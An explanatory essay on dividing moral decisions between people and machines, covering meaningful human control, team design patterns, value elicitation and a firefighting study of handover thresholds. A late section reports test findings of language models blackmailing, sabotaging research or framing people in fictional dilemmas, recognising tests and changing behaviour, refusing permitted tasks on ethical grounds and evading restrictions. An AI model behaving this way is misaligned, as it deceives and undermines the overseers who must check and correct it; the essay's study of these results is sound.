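# Designing human-computer teams for ethical decision-making

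## What it means for a human-computer team to act morally

A human-computer team is one or more people and one or more computer systems that share a task and affect each other's decisions. A recruiter who reads the applications that a program ranked highest works in such a team, as does an operator who supervises several surveillance drones. Some of these teams' decisions are moral because someone's welfare, rights or fair treatment is at stake, so they can be right or wrong as well as efficient or inefficient. Whoever builds the team has to settle which decisions the people and the machine each make, how work passes between them, and which of them can stop the other.

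Take a hospital with one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A program estimates how much each would gain from the bed and puts one of them first. The doctor on duty looks at the ranking, agrees and orders the transfer. That looks like a single decision by a doctor with some help from software, but it has at least seven parts:

- noticing that this is a moral decision and not routine bed management
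- gathering the facts about both patients
- weighing values, such as chance of survival against time already spent waiting
- deciding who gets the bed
- acting, here by moving the patient
- explaining the choice, for instance to the other patient's family
- answering for it if it turns out badly

Separating the parts makes it less obvious that the doctor made the decision. If the program ranks by chance of survival alone, its developers, or the committee that bought it, did the weighing months before either patient arrived. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, offer a similar breakdown. Besides sensing, deciding and acting, they list supporting tasks that a team has to assign to someone. Moral supervision means watching the work to notice when a moral decision has come up. Value elicitation means making people's moral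 values explicit so that a machine can apply them. Other tasks are explaining the moral context to a teammate and handover, which means passing a decision to another member along with the information needed to make it. They point out that when a person misses a moral decision, the machine makes it by default.

Designers can give a machine some share in most of these parts. Answering for the outcome is the hard part to share, because blame and punishment have no effect on software.

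### Three aims that can conflict

A hospital might want three things from the staff and program that allocate its beds. The first is that the bed goes to the right patient, so that the decision meets ethical standards whoever or whatever made it. The second is that a person stays in control and is answerable for the decision. The third is that staff behave no worse with the program than they would without it, examining patients as carefully and objecting as readily when something looks wrong. A single good design may not achieve all three, though people often talk as if it would.

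A human-computer team can be under human control and still make bad decisions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander is in control and fully answerable, but the attack is unlawful. A team can also make good decisions without meaningful human control. For example, a program might pick patients better than any doctor does while nobody in the hospital understands how it works.

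Competent people may not challenge a mistake if they believe a colleague has a better computer system. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried an automated defence system named Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because they believed Aegis gave its crew information they lacked. This is a plausible example of such deference, though the explanation was reconstructed after the fact and cannot be tested.

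Opinions are easier to collect than evidence of behaviour, but a modest study that records moral behaviour, meaning what people do when honesty, fairness, harm or cooperation is at stake, should usually count for more than a large survey of attitudes. If a survey asks doctors whether they would overrule a program they thought was wrong, most know the approved answer and can easily give it. Overruling the program at four in the morning takes time and may bring a reprimand. Doctors may also be unable to report the program's influence, because one who has slid into following its ranking may experience this as agreeing with it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Fewer would probably have predicted this of themselves.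 Those drivers trusted the car too much, which is not the same as behaving immorally, but people can also be wrong about how they would act in moral situations.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in such a team refer to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until the person gives the command. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but the person watches and can override it. With people out of the loop, the machine acts without human input. Human Rights Watch defined the terms this way for weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes much the same general usage, with "off the loop" as a variant of "out of the loop".

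In the hospital, a doctor is in the loop if she must confirm the program's ranking before any patient is moved. She is on the loop if the program assigns beds and she can reverse an assignment. Everyone is out of the loop if the program assigns beds overnight and nobody checks the assignments.

Official labels do not always follow these lines. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes that the US weapons directive uses "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons with nobody in the loop and for supervised ones. Human Rights Watch classes some supervised weapons as out-of-the-loop because it considers the supervision too limited to matter. That test seems right for other fields too. A doctor who has the power to reverse an assignment, but learns of it only after the patient has moved and the bed is full, should not count as on the loop.

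Having a person in the loop guarantees little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on. Nothing happens unless he presses it, but he has no information that would let him choose differently. Other people have the information and a real choice, but they misjudge what the machine can do or cannot respond well under pressure.

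### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The concept of meaningful human control is meant to cover what terms like "human in the loop" leave out. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it became common before people agreed on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. When people act partly through a machine, the same two tests can apply to the people and the machine together. The adapted tests are called tracking and tracing, and a system must pass both to be under meaningful human control.

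Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts or the reasons were different, as well as on how it behaved this time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A bed-allocation program could fail in the same way. If the sickest patients in its training records had mostly come by ambulance, it might learn to rank ambulance arrivals first. Its rankings would look excellent until a gravely ill patient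 walked in and was placed below less sick patients who had come by ambulance.

The definition does not settle whose reasons count. They may be those of the operator, the designer, the hospital or the legislature, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether a given system meets the definition. Designers can meet it by making the machine more responsive to the relevant reasons, or by changing its surroundings so that the hard cases do not arise. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the definition on a road that keeps cyclists out.

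Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets two conditions. They must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and they must understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which no one meets both conditions. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate what it can do.

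The person responsible when something goes wrong need not be the one at the screen at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive carefully at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a doctor who adopts a program without checking whether she will be able to overrule it may be held responsible later if she can't. Designers have a duty to make it feasible for her to check.

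When tracing fails, there may be a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of responsibility require that a person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known the likely consequences and was free to act otherwise. Computers can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

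A true gap differs from the older "problem of many hands", in which several people are at fault and it is hard to say who answers for what. The encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and many of those involved could have acted differently. Philosophers still dispute whether true gaps exist, but designers don't have to wait for an answer because the remedy is the same in both cases: ensuring beforehand that someone has the knowledge and means to act.

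Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate tracking and tracing into four properties engineers can work towards. The system should have an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations it may handle. Its people and machines should have compatible representations of the situation and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority to control the system, and there should be explicit links from the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible. The match between responsibility and control is perhaps the easiest property to check, and it already rules out the operator with the button and the light.

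None of this requires a person at the controls at the moment of action. Many critics of autonomous weapons disagree, and some hold that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Wood (2025) argues that limits set in advance can keep responsibility clear even when a weapon selects and engages targets with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this in principle, but in 2018 they doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition.

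### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Both conditions depend on a decision being able to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that these reasons often fail to single out one option. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, because the considerations are of different kinds and there is no common unit in which to add them up. If the two careers were exactly equal, tossing a coin would be fine, and any small improvement to one would decide the matter, but here a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice.

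For tracking, this means that even when a machine identifies every relevant reason, there may be no correct answer. Kozlovski considers three proposals for making tracking workable. The first counts only good reasons, not whatever happens to motivate people, and the second limits in advance which reasons the system considers. Under either, the remaining reasons can still fail to settle the choice. The third gives each reason a position on a scale, which assumes a unit of measurement that may not exist.

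Tracing becomes difficult when someone has to explain the team's decision. Suppose a program recommends that patient A receive an organ ahead of patient B, and gives A's age as the reason. Other factors favour B, so the doctor still cannot say why A came first. She may be able to show that the recommendation did not rest on a plainly bad reason, which Kozlovski thinks may be enough for deciding whether she deserves blame. But if she cannot see how the program weighed the factors, it is harder for her to justify the choice or claim that it reflects her own values.

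I would not call this a refutation, and Kozlovski does not present it as one.

Tracking and tracing can both remain necessary, but a system that satisfies them may still leave something to decide. How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. Kozlovski believes they are widespread, but he argues from examples and leaves real case studies to future work.

In the meantime, a designer could have the program decline to recommend anything when the reasons don't settle the choice, though a program that did this often would not be much use. Or a person could make the choice and take responsibility for it. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people in this position can give themselves a reason for an option by committing to it. If she is right, there is a case for leaving such choices to the doctor, or having the hospital commit openly to an option beforehand, rather than letting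 them depend on a program's hidden weights.

### Where these ideas came from

Researchers usually trace the study of how to divide work between people and machines to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report on air traffic control in which Fitts and nine other psychologists compared the abilities of the two. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information over long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines, in their view, were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. They added that nobody could foresee what machines might do in the future.

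In the entry on judgment, Fitts and his colleagues attributed good judgment largely to people's ability to store experience and recall the right piece of it years later. This looks like an early argument for leaving moral decisions to people, but machines have long since caught up on storage. Anyone who wants to keep those decisions with people today needs a different argument, such as the need for someone to answer for them. The group's finding that people make poor monitors, because they grow bored and inattentive, has lasted better. They proposed that machines should generally monitor people, whereas putting a person on the loop has the person monitor the machine.

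De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, document that the list remained in use for decades and defend it as a good approximation. Its critics reply that people and computers have no fixed strengths to divide up, because adding a computer changes what the people do well and badly. Some critics wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make automation a good team player.

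The debate over autonomous weapons drew attention to questions of control and responsibility. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them, partly because it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for the harm they caused. The campaign group Article 36 proposed the principle of meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban. Researchers then applied the principle of meaningful human control to self-driving cars, surgical robots and hiring.

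Around 2020, the two lines of work came together. Van der Waa and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon, if ever, build a machine able to make any moral decision alone, and proposed treating moral decision-making as a task for the whole team. Different members would take on parts of the task as the work unfolds, depending on the time available, who has the information, and how much moral weight the situation carries. They sketched four team design patterns, or reusable descriptions of who does what, ranging from a person making every moral decision to a machine making all of them. They applied the patterns on paper to surgical robots and surveillance drones, and left testing them to later research.

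## Choosing who makes the moral decisions

In 1977 the architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues described problems that recur in building and gave only the core of a solution to each. Upstairs bathrooms differ from house to house, for example, but they all need pipes, safe wiring and a floor that can bear the weight. *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (van Stijn, 2021) traces team design patterns to this idea. Each pattern specifies who does what, what makes the arrangement change, and who starts the change. It also lists what the arrangement demands of the people and the machine, so that a designer can compare it with others before anyone writes software.

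Van der Waa and colleagues' four patterns for moral decisions need different kinds of machine. Some need only an ordinary program, which can do the task but has no model of moral values. Others need a partial moral agent, which can support part of a moral decision, or a full moral agent, which can make the whole decision alone.

One surgical example is enough to compare the patterns. A robot is operating on a man's brain when a blood vessel tears. Repairing it would probably save his life but could leave him unable to speak or understand speech. Before the operation, he recorded that he would rather die than live like that, and the robot's software stores this record. The case adds detail to an example from van der Waa and colleagues, in which treating a complication conflicts with a patient's stated wishes about quality of life. Their example was hypothetical when they wrote it, because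 surgeons directly controlled the surgical robots of 2020.

### The person watches everything

In the pattern called human moral decision-maker, the robot operates while the surgeon follows the operation and takes over when she sees a moral decision coming. The robot needs no moral competence, but it must be able to halt and resume at any time. The surgeon must see the decision coming early enough to act and must understand what is at stake. Here she has to notice the tear, remember the man's statement and stop the robot before it starts the repair, which it would otherwise carry out as the next step.

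This arrangement makes it clear that the surgeon is responsible for every moral decision, including those she misses. But it depends entirely on her attention, and after four uneventful hours she may be drowsy or thinking about something else. People who supervise several machines can instead have too much to follow. Van der Waa and colleagues expect that operators with too many drones would lose track of what each one is seeing, and would approve too many or too few warnings to people on the ground.

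Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) also warn, in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, that the person can become a scapegoat. They give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver, who then gets the blame for a crash he had no real chance of preventing. A hospital that has one surgeon watch three robots would put her in the same position.

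There is a little evidence on how people feel about this workload. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with dog-shaped robots on a search-and-rescue mission in virtual reality. Several said that control over the robots was important to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight. The group was very small, but its opinions suggest that people may resist a pattern that makes them watch everything, even when they agree with its purpose.

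### The person watches only for moral decisions

Supported moral decision-making tries to lighten the surgeon's load by having her watch only for moral decisions instead of following each step of the operation. When she steps in, the robot explains the situation. In the example, she interrupts to repair the vessel, and the robot repeats the man's recorded wish and explains how each option would affect his quality of life. This gives a surgeon who would have made the repair by reflex a reason to stop and think. To do this, the robot must be a partial moral agent, because it has to pick out which facts matter morally.

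An explanation can also push the surgeon towards one answer. "The patient refused life without speech" and "the patient expressed concern about disability" might both summarise the same conversation but would probably lead to different operations. If the surgeon follows a slanted summary, she is formally responsible for a choice that the summary largely determined. Van der Waa and colleagues see a possible responsibility gap here.

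The saving in effort is also doubtful. They concede that watching for moral decisions may be as tiring as watching everything. The surgeon probably couldn't tell that a moral decision was near without knowing roughly what the robot was doing. The pattern makes more sense where moral decisions are easy to spot. For example, the operator of a surveillance drone flying low over empty ground can see when civilians come into view, and can then decide whether their privacy matters more than a thorough inspection.

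### The machine watches and calls the person

In coactive moral decision-making, the surgeon is on standby and free to do other work while the robot operates and watches for moral decisions. When it detects one, it calls her, brings her up to date and explains why the decision is moral. They then decide together. The robot might rule out options that conflict with its model of the relevant values, or suggest choices that turned out well before. The surgeon makes the final choice and operates by remote control.

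This frees a lot of human time, but nobody else is looking for the moral decisions that the robot fails to recognise. If its software treats the torn vessel as a routine repair, the surgeon never gets a call. When she does get one, she has not seen the operation so far and relies on the robot for nearly all her information about it. Van der Waa and colleagues think this could widen the responsibility gap. The vessel also keeps bleeding while she reads, so the handover may take too long.

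Van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) describe a lighter version, in which the machine only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision entirely to the person. This removes the machine's suggestions, which can bias the person but might also have helped. In either version, the designer needs a rule for when the machine should call in the person, such as a threshold on a moral sensitivity score.

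### The machine decides

Autonomous moral decision-making starts with value elicitation. Once developers have built the results into the machine, it does the task, watches for moral decisions and makes them. In the operating theatre, the robot would compare the likely result of the repair with the man's recorded wish and act on the comparison, so no surgeon would need to be available.

Besides speed, the pattern offers a kind of traceability, because investigators can look up what the man was asked, what he answered and whether the robot applied the answer. Van der Waa and colleagues add that this works only if the questions were adequate and the robot applies the answers faithfully.

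Deciding in advance fails when a case arises that nobody foresaw. Suppose the man gave his views on losing speech, but the torn vessel threatens his memory instead. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) uses the term "anticipatory awareness" for the foresight people need when they instruct a machine in advance. Its example is a drone told to photograph a village while avoiding its sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession, which its instructions don't cover, it may give offence while following them perfectly.

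### A procedure for choosing

Van der Waa and colleagues did not say when to use which pattern. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) offer more guidance in their work on military systems, which covers five forms of control, from steering a robot directly to working with it as a teammate. They advise designers to keep control direct unless there is a compelling reason not to. The reasons they accept are a fast tempo, a need for radio silence, poor communications and too many machines for the people available. Unpredictable surroundings and high risk favour direct control.

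For moral decisions in general, five questions cover most of what the four patterns require. The table gives the answers that favour each pattern.

| Question | Human decision-maker | Supported | Coactive | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Seconds can be enough, because the person is already following the work | Enough to take in an explanation | Enough to reach someone and brief them | Too little to involve anyone |
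| How many cases does each person have? | One, or a few with steady activity | A few, with moral decisions that are easy to spot | Many, with rare moral decisions | Too many, even if people handle only the moral decisions |
| Can someone undo the action? | No, so a person should be able to stop it first | No, and the facts are hard to recall under pressure | No, but the machine can safely wait | Yes, or waiting would do more harm than a mistake |
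| Can the machine recognise a moral decision? | No | No, but it can explain one that a person has spotted | Yes, reliably | Yes, and it can also weigh the options |
| Do people agree on the values? | No, so someone must judge each case | No, but they agree on which facts matter | Enough to say when the machine should call | Yes, and they have checked the results on real cases |

Designers should probably start by asking whether the machine can recognise a moral decision. If it can't, that rules out both the coactive and autonomous patterns, however convenient.

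The number of cases per person is easy to get wrong, because a workload that fits into the hour on average can still cause long delays. Suppose each drone in a fleet raises a moral decision on average once every 30 minutes, at random times, and each decision takes the operator two minutes. With ten drones, she is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and a decision waits an average of two minutes before she starts it. With fourteen drones, she is busy for 56 minutes and the average wait is about 14 minutes. The coactive pattern would stop working for urgent decisions well before her time was fully used.

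The answers will often conflict. In the brain operation there is little time and nobody can undo the result, but there is only one patient, and his values are on record. That favours having a surgeon in the room who follows the operation. It also makes sense for her to go over his statement with him the day before, when there is no hurry, so that she doesn't depend on the robot's summary.

Changing the job is sometimes better than picking the least bad pattern. If the robot can clamp the vessel and hold it for five minutes, there is time for a handover that would otherwise be too slow. Designers can also restrict where a machine acts alone. According to van Diggelen and colleagues (2023), crews use the autonomous mode of the Goalkeeper naval gun only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. One team can also use different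 patterns for different decisions. There is time for a person to choose where a drone patrols on a quiet day, but not to wait for a person's decision when someone is about to attack.

### Finding out what people value

Every pattern in which the machine recognises or weighs moral considerations requires some value elicitation. Van der Waa and colleagues mention several methods, including forced-choice experiments and value-sensitive design.

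In a forced-choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between two options while the researchers vary the options' features. A statistical model then estimates how much weight each feature carried. In a common version, each option's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the probability that someone picks A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give a probability of one half. So if half of the respondents would accept an extra 10 per cent risk of losing speech in exchange for two more years of life, the model treats the added risk and the added years as equal in value. This gives developers numbers they can use directly. However, the model produces an exchange rate even when respondents felt that the options could not be compared, which is the situation that worries Kozlovski.

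Value-sensitive design begins with the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) recommend bringing together soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to work through detailed scenarios, including some in which things go wrong. The group marks the points where values conflict. For example, the residents' privacy conflicts with the neighbourhood's safety when a robot searches a house for terrorists. This process takes longer than a survey, but it is more likely to reveal that the survey question would have been the wrong one. It produces reasons instead of weights, so someone still has to translate the results into software.

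People's choices can also contain biases that they would reject if they noticed them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used people's judgments about patients to guide a program that matches kidney donors with recipients. It left race out of the patient descriptions so that the algorithm could not learn to use it, but acknowledged that subtler biases might remain. A sensible further step would be to show people the weights their choices imply and ask whether they stand by them.

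Whose values designers should collect depends on the decision. A patient's wishes should count most in decisions about their own treatment. A committee or the public has to set the priorities for who gets a kidney, because every candidate has an interest in the answer. Designers can easily forget to ask the people under a surveillance drone, who also have a lot at stake.

A hospital that builds its system on a commercial language model also takes on values that the model's developer chose. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's own decision-making processes and ranks the businesses that deploy the model above its users. The hospital would come second, and its doctors and patients third.

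Values change, so people have to repeat the elicitation. Van Stijn suggests doing so after a set period or a set number of decisions, though van der Waa and colleagues admit that the right time is hard to determine. Some events should trigger it regardless of the schedule, such as a change in the law, a new group of patients, or a rise in the number of decisions that staff reverse. For an individual patient, the natural time is before each operation, since people may feel differently about disability once they have lived with it.

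### Biased predictions and patient data

In *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to a planned diabetes care system that would, among other tasks, predict who has or will develop type 2 diabetes. According to van Stijn's thesis, the disease runs a different course in people with a Surinamese or Hindu background than in people with European heritage. Deleting ethnicity from the data would therefore make predictions worse for some patients. Even if ethnicity is kept, predictions may still be less accurate for a minority group if the data include few patients from it.

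Methods for reducing the gap between groups usually lower average accuracy, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Some methods equalize the groups by withholding useful information about randomly chosen patients, so some patients whom the system could have diagnosed correctly get wrong results.

In the version where a person decides, a developer monitors accuracy overall and for each group, and stops the system to change the model when the balance between them is wrong. In the coactive version, the system measures its own accuracy for each group and alerts the developer when a gap exceeds a preset limit. In the autonomous version, it corrects itself according to values the developer specified, and people elicit those values again from time to time. The moral decision is unusually easy to recognise here because a gap in accuracy is a number, but the system will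 still miss a bias against any group that nobody listed.

Van Stijn describes four ways for a developer and a machine to choose a correction jointly, which may be the most useful part of this work. The machine can show what the developer did in similar situations, learn from those choices and suggest a method, or simulate the effects of the methods the developer is considering. It can also decide by itself that a correction is necessary, compare every available method and recommend one for the developer to review. All four count as joint decisions, but in the last the developer may do little more than click "accept", so anyone who calls a decision joint should specify which of these they mean.

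The thesis also covers consent to share patient data, where the patient is the person who decides. It describes six arrangements:

- a doctor explains the terms and reaches a decision with the patient
- software presents terms that the patient must accept or reject as a whole
- software does the same but checks the patient's understanding, for instance with a quiz
- the patient sets separate rules for each type of data and each recipient
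- the patient first says how much choice and help he wants, and the software adjusts the options
- software learns from the patient's earlier rules and proposes new ones for him to review

Some experimental evidence supports checking understanding. Van Stijn cites a 2013 study by Rowbotham and colleagues, in which people who saw a video and took an interactive quiz understood the risks of a research project substantially better than people who got a standard consent form.

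There is much less evidence for the patterns themselves. Van Stijn and colleagues asked 30 researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, to rate the patterns for reducing bias, and 20 did so. Most found the patterns understandable and thought they would apply to other systems. They most often gave a neutral answer when asked whether the patterns would lead to appropriate moral decisions, and several said they could not judge without knowing how the system would work in detail. Some objected to leaving such decisions to a single developer and wanted doctors, legislators and insurers involved. Participants who claimed more knowledge of ethics gave lower effectiveness ratings to the pattern in which the developer decides, but this may be chance, given the small sample and the many correlations tested. These ratings can't show whether a pattern improves anyone's decisions, which later experiments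 tested using simulated medical triage.

### Can a machine make moral decisions alone?

In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues wrote that the autonomous pattern could not be implemented effectively with the technology of the time. It requires people to elicit values adequately and developers to build them faithfully into the machine. The machine must also recognize moral decisions in time and understand what they involve.

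Spotting and understanding ethical problems now look achievable. A language model of late 2026 can read a patient's statement, point out that a proposed repair conflicts with it and set out the arguments on both sides. It is much harder to establish that a model has adopted the intended values and will apply them in situations it was not trained for.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. One model did so in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of these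 examples.

A quite different kind of training, on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test had improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This is encouraging for the autonomous pattern because it suggests that values can carry over from giving advice to taking action.

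These results support only limited conclusions. The tests measured whether a model refrains from plainly wrong actions. A robot deciding whether to repair the torn vessel must choose between two options that decent people could defend, and a model that never blackmails anyone might still choose badly. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action that their tests do not detect.

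However, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training in good behaviour could adopt different values if they had first read different documents about their intended values. Examples of good decisions therefore do not determine what a machine will value in new cases. Training can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in a test that resembled its training scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from that training.

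In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned behaviour by its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods but agreed with the conclusion. But a hospital would need a much stronger assurance than a low risk of catastrophe before relying on a machine's values.

The case for letting machines decide alone rests partly on time and scale. Sometimes there is no time to involve a person, and insisting on it means that nobody makes the decision. Matching kidney donors with recipients involves so many combinations that no person could search them. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) point out that refusing to use a machine can also do harm, as when soldiers come under fire because their army ruled out sending a robot. They add that if all of a machine's values come from people,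 its decisions may be under indirect human control.

One argument against letting machines make moral decisions is that they have no experience of grief, fear or regret, so their morality can only be a shallow simulation. This matters if a good moral decision requires feeling what is at stake, but it matters less to a patient who mainly wants the right outcome and may prefer a calm surgeon.

A stronger objection is that the machine is difficult to check. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, so good results may not hold in real use. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia reports that in Anthropic's tests the model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes resisted permitted tasks on ethical grounds and sometimes evaded restrictions to reach a goal. Anthropic was concerned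 that such context-dependent judgments make a model's behaviour difficult to predict. Mistakes could also spread further than they do among surgeons, because copies of one program will tend to make the same error.

On balance, "impossible" is now too strong a word, but nobody can yet show that a machine will decide well across moral situations generally. The autonomous pattern is easiest to defend where the range of cases is narrow, people have agreed on the values and tested them on realistic examples, and mistakes are either reversible or less harmful than delay. The man's statement about losing his speech could meet that standard for the one outcome he described, if his doctors had confirmed it with him shortly before the operation. If the tear threatens his memory instead, the robot should clamp the vessel and call the surgeon.

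## Passing sensitive decisions from machine to person

A machine that calls a person only for moral decisions needs a rule for when to call. Under run-time allocation, the machine applies this rule as it works. It scores each situation for moral sensitivity, or how much moral weight it carries. If the score is below a threshold, the machine makes the decision itself. Otherwise, it hands the decision to the person, who can also take back any decision the machine keeps.

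*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a machine of this kind, built for simulated firefighting and tested with 72 people. The study shows where the numbers in such a rule come from.

### Scoring moral sensitivity

The Rotterdam Fire Brigade already works with a firefighting robot. The researchers asked the brigade's experts which features of a fire matter most in four decisions that a team of firefighters and a robot has to make. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of written scenarios from 0 (not sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive), and described changes that would have led them to a different rating. This produced 1,153 ratings, more than half of which must come from the described changes, because each person saw at most eight scenarios.

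For each decision, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the rating. In the table, a number in front of a bracket applies only if the condition in the bracket is true.

| Decision | Predicted moral sensitivity (M) |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to putting out fires | 0.37 + 3.74 (victims unknown) + 4.63 (one victim) + 4.65 (several) + 0.002 × minutes to collapse + 0.39 (fire source unknown) |
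| Extinguish first, or evacuate first | 2.20 + 0.31 × number of victims − 0.41 (smoke spreading at normal speed) − 2.22 (smoke spreading slowly) + 1.73 (fire source unknown) |
| Send firefighters in to find the fire source | 3.58 + 2.27 (victims unknown) + 3.76 (one victim) + 3.26 (several) − 0.020 × minutes to collapse − 0.61 (temperature above the safety limit) − 1.48 (temperature below it) |
| Send firefighters in to rescue a victim | 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes to collapse − 1.91 (temperature below the safety limit) − 0.48 (victim close to the fire source) |

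Suppose the robot has just entered the building. Nobody knows how many victims there are or where the fire started, and the building will stand for another 150 minutes. For the choice between searching and putting out fires, M = 0.37 + 3.74 + 0.002 × 150 + 0.39 = 4.80. M rises to 5.69 if the team learns that there is exactly one victim, and falls to 1.06 if it learns that the building is empty. The time left has little effect on M here, since all 150 minutes add only 0.30.

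The formulas summarise what the raters felt, and some of the terms are surprising. For the decision whether to look for the fire source, a temperature near the safety limit scores higher than one clearly above or below it, perhaps because a clear reading settles the decision. The rescue formula is unreliable for situations very different from the two scenarios the raters read, both of which put the building 30 minutes from collapse. For a cool building 150 minutes from collapse, with a victim far from the fire, it gives −2.94, which is below the scale's minimum.

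### Choosing the threshold

The raters also rated, from −3 to +3, how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision. A second regression showed that average comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold and built machines with a lower threshold of 3.5 and a higher one of 5.0. In the example where M is 4.80, the person decides if the threshold is 3.5 or 4.2, and the machine decides if it is 5.0.

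This is better than letting a programmer pick a number. But it measures when people become uneasy, which may not be when the machine starts to decide badly. It is also an average, so some raters were probably uneasy well below 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for when a person should make a decision.

### Two machines that many people could not tell apart

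Each of the 72 participants worked with both machines, which differed only in their thresholds. The task was to search 14 offices in a burning building and rescue the victims within 15 minutes. The machine with the 3.5 threshold handed over 70.62 per cent of decisions, and the one with the 5.0 threshold handed over 18.58 per cent. Yet only 38 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed a difference between the machines. Of those, 22 preferred the 3.5 machine, 11 preferred the 5.0 machine and 5 had no preference.

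When the machine with the 5.0 threshold kept a decision that scored 4.2 or more, participants took it back about 27 per cent of the time, with large differences between people. I think this is the most important result in the study, because the person's right to take decisions back is supposed to make up for a threshold that is too high, and it did so only partly. Designers should therefore choose the threshold as if nobody will correct it.

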